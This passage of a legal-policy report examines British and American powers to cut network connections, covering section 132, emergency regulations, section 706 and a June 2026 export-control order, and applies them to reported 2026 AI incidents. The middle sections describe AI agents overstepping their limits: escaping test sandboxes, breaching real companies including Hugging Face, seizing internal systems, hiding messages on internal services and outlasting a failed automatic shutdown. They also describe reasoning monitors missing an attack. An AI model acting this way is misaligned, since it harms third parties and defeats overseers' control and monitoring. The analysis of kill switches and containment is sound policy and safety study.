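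Section 132 provides the legal basis, although a challenger could argue that its wording is too vague. Public safety, health and national security are legitimate aims under Article 10. Most of the argument would concern necessity, which British courts treat as a question of proportionality. They ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

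The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to an internet block in Ahmet Yıldırım v Turkey (2012). A Turkish court wanted to block one website that it considered insulting to Atatürk, the country's founder. The authorities blocked all of Google Sites, the service that hosted it, and a student lost access to his own unrelated academic site. The European court found a violation of Article 10, partly because nobody had properly considered whether a narrower block was possible.

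A minister would therefore find a few hours' shutdown around suspected bombs much easier to defend than an indefinite shutdown across a region. The text of section 132 permits both. It contains no time limit or duty to minimise the harm, so much of the restraint that a newer law would impose through detailed conditions has to come from the Human Rights Act.

### The 2011 riots

Ministers came closest to a public debate about using these powers in 2011. Internet shutdowns were in the news that spring after Egypt's. The culture department told The Independent that ministers would use the powers only in response to "a very serious threat", such as a major cyber attack. It added that a provider could appeal, and that any decision would have to comply with the Human Rights Act.

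This is the clearest official account of when the government would use section 132, but it describes a policy, which a later government could change without changing the law. The Act sets a lower threshold.

Riots broke out in London on 6 August 2011 and spread to other English cities. Some rioters organised through BlackBerry Messenger, an encrypted messaging service popular with teenagers. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that the government was considering whether to "stop people communicating via these websites and services" when it knew they were plotting violence. Global Voices' *United Kingdom* (2011) took this to mean suspending particular users' accounts, though some MPs wanted to shut down whole services.

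Tim Godwin, the acting head of London's Metropolitan Police, told MPs that he had asked about switching the services off and considered the legality very doubtful. He seems not to have been convinced that section 132 clearly covered BlackBerry Messenger in a riot. He also regarded the messages as useful intelligence.

On 25 August Theresa May, the Home Secretary, met the police and executives from Facebook, Twitter and BlackBerry's maker, Research in Motion. The government then announced that it was not seeking new powers to close social networks, as Firstpost's *UK govt not seeking to close social media in riots* (2011) reports. Section 132 remained in force, so a minister with the necessary grounds could still have used it.

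China Daily's *Blackberry would close service if ordered* (2011) reports that Research in Motion's Stephen Bates told a parliamentary committee in September that the company would obey an order to close its service. He expected the authorities to order the mobile networks to close, and his company to help the operators comply. That matches the structure of section 132, which is much better suited to stopping carriers than an individual app. A shutdown aimed at BlackBerry Messenger could therefore have cut off people calling for help.

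In Pinsent Masons' *Social network shutdowns during times of disorder not justified, MPs say*, the technology lawyer Danvers Baillieu also questioned whether Ofcom had any jurisdiction over Facebook, and whether it could order a network such as BT to block selected websites. His first doubt is well founded, because Facebook largely provides content and carries few of the signals itself. The second is more debatable, because Ofcom can restrict a provider's entitlement in any respect it specifies, which could include banning it from carrying traffic to a particular site. However, the Online Safety Act 2023 created a separate procedure in which Ofcom must ask a court to have a site blocked, so a judge might hesitate to find the same power in section 132, which lacks that safeguard.

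In December the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded that switching off social media in widespread disorder would be "actively unhelpful". None of its witnesses recommended it. The MP David Lammy had called for the suspension of BlackBerry Messenger during the riots, but he changed his mind because the police restored order without it. The committee thought that flooding the streets with officers finally ended the riots, according to UK Parliament's *Home Affairs Committee concludes police failed to appreciate magnitude of riot task* (2011). This is evidence that a shutdown was unnecessary during the riots, but it is little evidence about a cyber attack, where the network itself carries the harm and more police officers would not help.

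### Whether anyone has used section 132

There is no known case of a minister using section 132. BBC Science Focus' *Is it possible to turn off the internet worldwide?* states that the government has never used its legal power to cut off the internet. This is a passing remark in a popular science magazine about a national shutdown, so it does not rule out a narrow direction to a single company. The government does not appear to have published a list of directions or a statement that there have been none.

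The lack of evidence makes it safe to say that no minister has used section 132 to close a major public network, because customers would have noticed and the provider would have been free to explain the closure. It is likely that no minister has used it at all, but this is unconfirmed, because a restriction on a small company's private network could more easily have escaped attention.

Police have cut off communications in Britain without using section 132. After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, the City of London Police had O2 close its mobile network to the public around Aldgate station for several hours so that emergency workers with specially registered phones could get through. The police used an arrangement with the mobile companies. A later version of it, the Mobile Telecommunication Privileged Access Scheme, lets a senior police commander notify operators of a major incident so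 that they can protect responders' access. In April 2019, the transport police had the Wi-Fi switched off at some London Underground stations during climate protests.

These officials, like San Francisco's transit agency in 2011, did not need an emergency statute because the companies or agencies that controlled the equipment cooperated. This may be the main reason section 132 has gone unused. It matters only when a provider refuses, or wants a legal order to protect itself from angry customers. Even the riots of August 2024, which followed false online claims about a murder suspect and spread to more than two dozen places, did not lead to any known direction under the section.

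A national shutdown would also be hard to carry out. In 2011 Harding counted more than 3,000 internet providers and at least ten undersea cables. Because a direction takes effect when Ofcom notifies the provider, a complete shutdown could have required thousands of notifications. Closing the London Internet Exchange, which then handled about 80 per cent of the country's internet traffic, would have been quicker. But many networks also connect to each other directly, and some mobile operators could have routed their traffic through Germany or Spain.

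### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Discussions of a British shutdown usually mention Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 alongside section 132. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations, temporary laws that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. They can requisition or destroy property, ban movement and create criminal offences. By the end of 2025 no government had used Part 2 either.

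The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in part of the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries and disruption to health services, energy supplies or a "system of communication". The Act was therefore written mainly to deal with the loss of communications rather than their deliberate closure. Global Network Initiative describes the regulations as a way to protect or restore networks such as Vodafone's, but says they could "in theory" extend to other actions.

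The King makes the regulations by formal order, on ministers' advice. If waiting for that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone. Either way, there must be an actual or imminent emergency and an urgent need for measures to deal with it. Existing law must also be too slow or possibly too weak, or there must be no time to check whether it is adequate. Each regulation must be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency.

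| | Section 132 | Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Any threat to public safety or health, or a national security need | Serious damage to welfare, the environment or security |
| Who must obey | Communications providers | Anyone the regulations cover |
| Parliament's role | None | Must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them; can amend or cancel them |
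| Duration | Indefinite | At most 30 days, after which ministers can make new regulations |
| Maximum penalty | A fine | Three months in prison and a fine |

Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and Parliament must return early if it is on a long break. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and courts can strike them down for breaching it, which they cannot do to an Act of Parliament.

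Under the rule about existing law, a minister who wants to close an ordinary phone network would find it hard to show that emergency regulations are necessary, because section 132 already allows the closure. Part 2 is more useful where section 132 is not enough, such as when a business is not a communications provider, or when an operator refuses to obey and officials need to switch off its equipment themselves.

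Governments have been reluctant to use Part 2 even in a severe emergency. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, ministers relied on public health law and asked Parliament for a new Act instead. They argued that the emergency powers were for situations that left no time to legislate. A fast-moving attack on computer networks would fit that description better than a pandemic that ministers had seen coming for weeks. But nobody has tested how quickly officials could draft, approve and enforce such regulations.

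### Ofcom's own power and the Huawei directions

Ofcom can also suspend a provider without a minister's direction, under section 98 of the *Communications Act 2003*. It needs grounds to accuse the provider of breaking one of its conditions or a binding commitment. The breach must have caused, or created an immediate risk of, a serious threat to public safety, public health or national security, or serious economic or operational problems for other providers or for users. Ofcom needs only reasonable grounds for *suspecting* that the case is urgent, a lower threshold than the minister's under section 132. But it cannot use this power against a provider that has followed the rules, even if someone else is using its network to cause a disaster.

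The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 added more powers to the 2003 Act, largely because of concerns about Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport said the Act was meant to strengthen the security rules for public networks and services. Ministers can now order providers to limit or stop using a particular supplier's equipment on national security grounds. In October 2022 they ordered 35 providers to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. Providers that disobey risk fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover. The orders show that ministers are willing to give binding instructions to the whole industry, but companies had years to comply, and the orders were meant to keep the networks running.

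## What cutting a connection would have stopped in the AI incidents of 2026

No government is known to have shut down a network because of an AI system. In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got into real outside systems during tests. The companies have published enough dates to judge what an order to a network provider could have achieved.

Most of the incidents began in cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer gives a model a target in a closed practice network and measures how well it can break in. Developers turn off many of the model's usual safeguards for these tests to see its full ability. That leaves the closed network as the main protection, and in most of these cases the network had a gap.

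### Break-ins that ended before anyone noticed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic began reviewing records of 141,006 past test runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found three incidents in those records the next, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, in records that the first search had missed. In all four, the instructions stated that Anthropic's model, Claude, had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

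Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. An unreleased research model also broke into a company's systems, but stopped after concluding that they were real.

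Anthropic reported in September that each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. An official who knew what was happening might have cut a connection in that time, but nobody knew. Of the three organisations in the July review, the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. The PyPI package was online for about an hour before PyPI's own security systems removed it. By then it had already run on the 15 systems, so a carrier could not have prevented that by cutting Anthropic's connection afterwards.

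In May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular, which also built the environments for Anthropic's tests. Google said the model did no damage and stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google disclosed the incident only in September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Irregular was also involved in a similar incident at Meta, which Meta confirmed in August.

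If Gemini stopped by itself, an order to cut its connection would have made no difference. But a government could not rely on a model to stop. When Anthropic reran its research model from different points in the incident, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Officials would hardly have needed section 132 to cut that connection, since they were running the test.

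### Eleven days in July

The longest of the well-documented break-ins was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol when agents running on them got onto the internet on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents reached the internet and six days after the main break-in ended.

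Hugging Face noticed the attack first. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies connected their investigations on 20 July, after comparing stolen credentials.

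Until then, a government would have known about an attack but not which building to disconnect. The agents had also sent some of their traffic through an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company. If officials had blocked the addresses Hugging Face could see, they might have cut off that customer and left OpenAI's agents online. Officials could instead have disconnected Hugging Face, a step the company could have taken itself. That would have stopped the theft but also cut off Hugging Face's users.

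OpenAI had earlier chances to act. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the service, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

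The restart failed because OpenAI had blocked only the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents found another. A government that closed a link for two days and then reopened it could have the same problem, because the closure alone would not change the agents or fix whatever had let them out.

OpenAI eventually used disconnection successfully. On 20 July it initially denied all outbound network access to jobs in the affected research environment, according to its August technical report. An order to its carriers that day would have been a cruder version of the same measure and would probably have arrived later.

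Governments would have known even less about some of OpenAI's other incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. In June another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The Australian authorities did not hear about it until September.

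### The automatic shutdown that failed

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

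In this case the operator knew about the problem while it was happening and its own shutdown did not work, so an order was more likely to help. Two and a half hours might have been long enough for a minister or President to act, if they learned of the problem at once. But OpenAI's staff could still stop the model by hand, so a phone call telling them to do so would have been quicker than finding and instructing every carrier.

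### Thirty-five seconds and the steps before it

OpenAI has since changed how it stops its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes controls for each stage from research to public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

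A central system connects all the jobs in which OpenAI's researchers run models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to stop output even if the system itself goes down, which is the right response to the September failure. A government would have to go through more people than OpenAI does to cut a connection.

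| Step | OpenAI stopping its own model | US order under section 706 | UK direction under section 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the problem | Monitoring software or staff | The operator or a victim tells the government | The operator or a victim tells the government |
| Deciding | OpenAI staff, or an automatic rule | The President issues a proclamation and finds the closure necessary | A Secretary of State needs reasonable grounds to believe it necessary |
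| Passing on the decision | The central system | The President or the OSTP director orders the closure | Ofcom writes to the provider |
| Carrying it out | The central system | The facility's owner or government officials | The provider |
| Time from decision to result | Up to 35 seconds | No set time | No set time |

Even if officials completed their steps within an hour of the decision, they would take about a hundred times as long as OpenAI. An hour is optimistic, since neither government is known to have practised cutting a data centre's links under these laws.

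The 35 seconds exclude the time taken to notice the problem and decide what to do, which made up most of the delay in July. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff saw the alert and chose not to stop the test. In September OpenAI told members of Congress that its researchers and security engineers had 30 minutes to check whether an alert was genuine. It said it was working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

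Monitors can also miss an incident. When Anthropic tested several on its own incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But one type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. OpenAI's system covers only OpenAI's research jobs, so it would not help with a stolen copy of a model or a model that anyone can download.

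In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised keeping an emergency shutdown capability. The incidents support that advice, because the people running a system can usually stop it faster and more precisely than a government can. The incidents also suggest that operators should test the shutdown regularly and keep a manual method that does not depend on the automatic one.

### What a disconnection leaves running

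Agents can do a lot of damage without leaving the operator's own network. From 13 to 19 July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company's internal systems and eventually gained full control of a research cluster. Cutting the company's outside links would have stopped them from getting material from the internet, but it would not have protected the machines they could already reach.

Stopping one group of agents may not end an attack, either. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found stolen keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that they had used for messages, which a carrier cannot do by closing a cable.

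A shutdown can also miss copies of a model. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every job using the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July it shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. If OpenAI needed ten days from the alert of 19 July to find the last of its own models, a government working from outside would probably need longer, unless it could rely on the company's records.

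There is no sign that the models had copied themselves elsewhere. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to do so in the three incidents it described in July, and the extra version at OpenAI was the company's own. The danger is greater with models that developers publish for anyone to run, and OpenAI expects such models to reach similar abilities soon. A government could then disconnect one site, but someone abroad could still run the same model on other machines.

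Finding every network connection out of a building is also harder than it looks. Large technology companies run private fibre between their data centres that bypasses public internet providers. Many sites have a satellite or mobile backup, and engineers often keep a separate connection for repairing equipment when the main network fails. OpenAI's agents opened new internet-facing connections after taking over the research cluster, but these were set up in software and still needed a physical link. An order to close every physical link would therefore cut them off, while a list of internet addresses to block could be out of date within minutes.

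In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, considered a much larger version of this, a global internet shutdown, as a possible last resort against a rogue AI. He also considered using an electromagnetic pulse to destroy electronics and sending other AI programs to hunt down the rogue AI. He was pessimistic about all three options. But he was writing about an AI that had already spread around the world, so his conclusions have little bearing on cutting the links at a known building.

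### Who else loses the network

Egypt's internet shutdown in 2011 gives a rough idea of what disconnecting a country costs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that five days offline directly cost at least $90 million, or about $18 million a day. The estimate left out losses in businesses such as tourism and call centres. It would be much too low for Britain or the United States today, because both are richer than Egypt was and far more payments and public services now depend on the internet.

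An accident in Canada is a better guide to the effect on emergency services. On 8 July 2022 a faulty update took down the network of Rogers, one of the country's largest telecoms companies, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Some people could not reach 911, and debit card payments failed across the country. Many of the staff who had to fix the network relied on it for their own phones and internet access, so at first they struggled to contact each other.

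A government that closed a carrier to protect hospitals from AI agents could cause the same problems. Hospitals use outside networks for patient records, test results and calls to staff, and their security teams would need a connection to get help and software fixes. If the hospitals shared the carrier with the data centre, closing it would stop much of the response as well as the attack.

Closing one data centre's links would do far less harm than closing a carrier, but it could still affect other countries. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world, including those of several British banks and the UK tax authority. An American order closing a large shared site in Virginia might interrupt services in London, and British ministers would have no say in it.

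These drawbacks are a reason to prefer the narrowest order that closes every path, and to prepare it in advance, because someone has to know which cables serve the building, who owns them and which other customers would lose service.

### The test case

A government order would be most useful when the agents are still attacking, someone knows where they are running, and the operator has tried and failed to stop them. No incident in 2026 clearly met all three conditions, but the test case does.

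The agents in Virginia and near London are still breaking into hospital systems, and the operator has told both governments which buildings the agents are running in. The operator's automatic shutdown has failed, as OpenAI's did in September, and the agents have locked out its engineers, who therefore cannot stop the computers remotely. Neither country is at war, and there is no sign that a foreign government is involved.

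The operator has asked the carriers that run the fibre links and satellite backups to disconnect both buildings, but they will not do it without a legal order. Other companies keep machines in the same buildings and would lose their connections too, and some of the hospitals use the same carriers.

The American and British governments would each have to close every fibre link and the satellite connection at the site in their own country. If either government closed the fibre links an hour before the satellite connection, the agents could use that hour to pass stolen credentials to the other site, much as OpenAI's agents shared them on their message board.

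If both orders worked, the agents could not reach any more hospitals, but the links would need to stay closed until people had gone into both buildings and shut the machines down.

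## Whether section 706 could take an AI system offline

In the test case, the carriers in Virginia will cut the fibre and the satellite backup if they receive a legal order. The President could issue one for the satellite link almost at once under section 706. For the fibre, the President would first have to proclaim a war, or a threat of war, involving the United States, but the only known attackers are AI agents in an American building.

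### Whether AI agents can be a "threat of war"

A President who wanted to issue that proclamation would have some respectable arguments. Section 706(d) does not mention an enemy state, and the lack of a definition of "war", which Joyce complains about in JURIST, would also help the President. American law has long recognised wars against enemies that are not states. In the Prize Cases (1863), the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of the Confederacy, which the United States never recognised as a country. The Court left it to the President to decide whether the rebellion was serious enough to treat as a war. In 2001 Congress authorised force against the nations, organisations and individuals behind the September 11 attacks.

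The harm could also be warlike. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that cyber activities leading directly to deaths or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force under international law. An attack that disabled intensive care units might cause that much harm, whether a person or an AI system carried it out.

But the Confederacy and al-Qaeda were groups of people who had chosen to fight, had leaders and political aims, and could have surrendered. The Virginia agents are software that an American company started and then lost control of. Koh was describing rules for how states treat each other, and no state has acted here. Most people would call the break-ins an accident or a disaster, or perhaps a crime if someone at the company had been reckless.

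The wording of section 706 also counts against the President. The radio clause lists "public peril" and "disaster" separately from war. Those terms cover dangerous events with no enemy behind them, but Congress left them out of the wire clause. The omission would have no effect if any sufficiently harmful event were a threat of war. The wire power also lasts until six months after the "termination" of the war or threat, which fits a conflict that ends with a treaty better than a fault that engineers might fix within hours.

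The case against the President is stronger. AI agents with no state or armed group behind them could cause a national emergency, but they are not a threat of war in the sense Congress meant in 1942.

The one exception could arise if the Virginia agents broke into hospitals in Russia or China. The government there might mistake this for an American attack and threaten to retaliate. Section 706 does not specify who must make the threat or why, so the President could then truthfully proclaim a threat of war, even though a software failure had led to it.

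Evidence that a foreign state was involved would change the argument even more. Investigators might find, for example, that the agents were sending stolen passwords to a server that a foreign intelligence service uses. A government that disables another country's hospitals is threatening that country in the ordinary sense of the word, and the President could act on a suspicion because section 706 sets no standard of proof.

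Presidents have been reluctant to describe cyber attacks in these terms, even when confident that a state was responsible. Barack Obama blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures but called it "cyber vandalism", not an act of war. A proclamation would increase tensions with a nuclear-armed country, perhaps because of a false clue.

The suspicion might also not last long. In November 2026, outages and disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said officials had investigated and ruled out both a cyberattack and a coordinated operation by a foreign state (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). After such a finding, a President could hardly proclaim in good faith that the same outages were a threat of war.

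### Closing the satellite link but not the fibre

The President could close the satellite backup without citing war, because the dish on the data centre's roof is a station for radio communication and a proclaimed national emergency is enough. The President would have to declare a new emergency, or at least issue a new proclamation that names section 706. The emergency over foreign cyber attacks that Obama declared in 2015, and that later presidents renewed, relies on a different statute.

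Closing the satellite link alone would achieve almost nothing, because the agents are using the fibre and the link is a backup. Closing it might make things worse if the operator's engineers were trying to use it to get back into their own systems.

The radio power would be useful if the fibre carriers agreed to disconnect the building and only the satellite company refused. The agents would then depend on the satellite link, which the President could close. This is the only version of the test case in which section 706 clearly works without a threat of war. Congress added the wire power in 1942 because people cut off from one medium could switch to the other. That problem remains in emergencies without war or a threat of war, because the President can then use the radio power but not the wire power.

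### How much of the data centre the President could close

If the President did proclaim a threat of war, the government would next have to decide what to close. Section 706(d) applies to a "facility or station for wire communication". In a typical data centre, the carriers' cables enter a connection room, often called a meet-me room, where they join the cables of the companies that rent space. Routers and switches direct traffic between that room and the server halls, which contain the processors running the agents.

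The connection room and its routers are a wire facility on any reading of the statute. To cover the server halls, the government would need the broad reading, which includes everything incidental to transmission. It would argue that the agents receive their data by wire and can reach a hospital only by sending signals out again. That argument might succeed for the whole building if the data centre exists mainly to connect networks to each other.

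In a building full of AI processors, the transmission is incidental to the computing, because the signals carry data for the processors to work on. The argument reverses this relationship by treating the processors as equipment that helps signals travel.

A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in American Library Association v. FCC (2005). The FCC had required digital televisions to recognise a copy-protection code, claiming authority over the sets on the ground that the Act's definitions cover apparatus for receiving broadcasts. The court held that the definitions cover a receiver only while it is taking part in a transmission, not when it processes the programme afterwards. By the same reasoning, a processor working out an agent's next step is not engaged in wire communication, though the server is when it sends the result. The case concerned the FCC's powers rather than the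 President's, but the same definitions apply to both.

An AI data centre therefore probably contains a wire facility but is not itself one. The President could close the connection room and have its routers removed, which would cut the agents' cable connections to the outside. But an order under section 706 could not make anyone switch off the servers. Putting a government department in control would not get around this limit, because on the narrow reading the Army would control only the communications equipment. It could run the whole building and cut its power only on the broad reading.

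In the test case this may not matter much, because the operator wants the agents stopped. Once the links are down, its engineers can turn the machines off in person without an order. But an uncooperative operator could leave the servers running and reconnect them when the emergency power lapses, or carry the model out of the building on a disk.

The radio clause would not let the President take the servers offline. In any proclaimed national emergency, the President can amend FCC rules for devices that emit radio energy, and these rules cover computers because their circuits leak small amounts of it. But subsection (g) allows only amendments that the FCC could make itself, and the FCC regulates these stray emissions to prevent interference. A rule against running AI agents would have nothing to do with interference.

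A well-drafted order would name the cables that serve the AI operator and leave the other tenants connected. In 2010 a Senate committee doubted whether section 706 allowed narrow measures such as blocking malicious code. Closing one named cable is easier to defend, because a cable and the equipment at its end can reasonably count as a facility on their own.

### Why the priority power would not help

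Conaty has suggested that a President could use the wartime priority power in subsection (a) to slow down data centres. The President could not use that power in Virginia, because the country is not at war. Even in wartime, it would not stop the agents, because their break-ins need little capacity and would continue after hospital traffic was given priority.

The power also applies only to what the U.S. Code calls a "carrier subject to this chapter". Under the Act, a carrier is a common carrier for hire, which roughly means a company that offers to carry anyone's messages on the same general terms. A telecoms company has that status only for the services that qualify, so it can be a carrier when it connects phone calls but not when it sells something else.

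In January 2025, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled that broadband internet access is an "information service", so companies are not common carriers when they sell it. The judges interpreted the Act for themselves, because in 2024 the Supreme Court had told lower courts to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear laws. The campaign groups that had defended the net neutrality rules in the case decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review it.

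Under the priority power, a President could therefore still order a phone company to connect military calls first during a war. The President would have a much weaker legal basis for ordering the same company to speed up military traffic on its household broadband.

The ruling does not settle the status of the Virginia fibre links. The FCC's rules covered the mass-market internet access that households and small businesses buy, while a large data centre usually leases dedicated capacity or negotiates its own contract. The company supplying that capacity may be a carrier for that service if it offers it to any customer, but may not be if it chooses its customers and negotiates with each of them.

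### The order, the carriers and the courts

With a proclamation and a finding of necessity in place, the President or the director of the White House science office could issue the closure order in minutes. The carriers in the test case have said they want an order, so the threat of prosecution would hardly matter. They would worry more about lawsuits from the other tenants.

The legal immunity in subsection (a) covers only priority orders, so it would not protect a carrier that closed a facility. If a court later decided there had been no threat of war, the other tenants might sue the carriers for breach of contract. Commercial contracts often excuse failures caused by a government order, but a carrier's lawyers might hesitate if they thought the order was invalid. A written opinion from the Justice Department would probably reassure them.

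The operator would not challenge an order it had asked for, so the most likely challengers are companies that rent space in the same building and have lost their connections. They would have little chance of getting a court to review whether the closure was necessary. In Dalton v. Specter (1994), a case about closing military bases, the Supreme Court held that judges cannot review a decision Congress has left to the President's discretion.

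The tenants would do better to argue about what "threat of war" and "facility" mean in the statute. Judges disagreed over a similar question of interpretation in 2025. President Trump had proclaimed that a Venezuelan gang was carrying out an invasion or "predatory incursion", which would let him deport its alleged members under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. In May a federal judge in Texas took the facts in the proclamation as true but ruled that they did not amount to an invasion or an incursion under the Act. Less than two weeks later, a judge in Pennsylvania ruled for the government on that point.

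A judge who followed the Texas approach could believe everything the President said about the agents and the hospitals and still find no threat of war. The 2026 tariff ruling, which read emergency powers strictly, would support that finding. But no judge would want to reconnect the agents during the attack, so the tenants' best hope in the first few days would be an order that restored their own connections and left the operator's closed.

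### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two commercial AI models it had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and did not explain the security concern in detail. The order's ban on foreign nationals extended to Anthropic's own staff. By 12:25 the next morning, Fortune (2026) was reporting that the company had switched off both models for everyone. The government had taken them off the market in about seven hours, without a proclamation, a hearing or a published order.

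The law firm Mayer Brown set out the legal basis in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. He relied on two powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
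- A regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). But those letters concerned particular customers, while this one covered every foreigner in the world.

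Mayer Brown found two more reasons to doubt it. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It was also treating remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet generally did not count as an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the department did not already have that power.

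The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he later withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

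Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there had been an emergency. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review by other departments and said the law did not require one. The government has not published its evaluation, so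 outsiders cannot tell who was right.

### Criticism of the order

Much of the criticism was about the method. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and objected that the government had used export law for a purpose it was not designed for, after customers had come to rely on the models. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

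The letter's lasting effect may be on other companies. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on a "voluntary framework" for showing new models to the government before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that the President could not have imposed it without statutory authority. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework.

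In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner describes the result as a licensing system in all but name. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that this order may have been legitimate. He objects that a President can now decide in secret who gets the most powerful models, and could favour allies or punish critics. He wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendlier to the administration's technology policy, had already reached the same diagnosis in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). By October the framework was still secret. Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that the public did not know which models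 it covered or who was allowed to read it.

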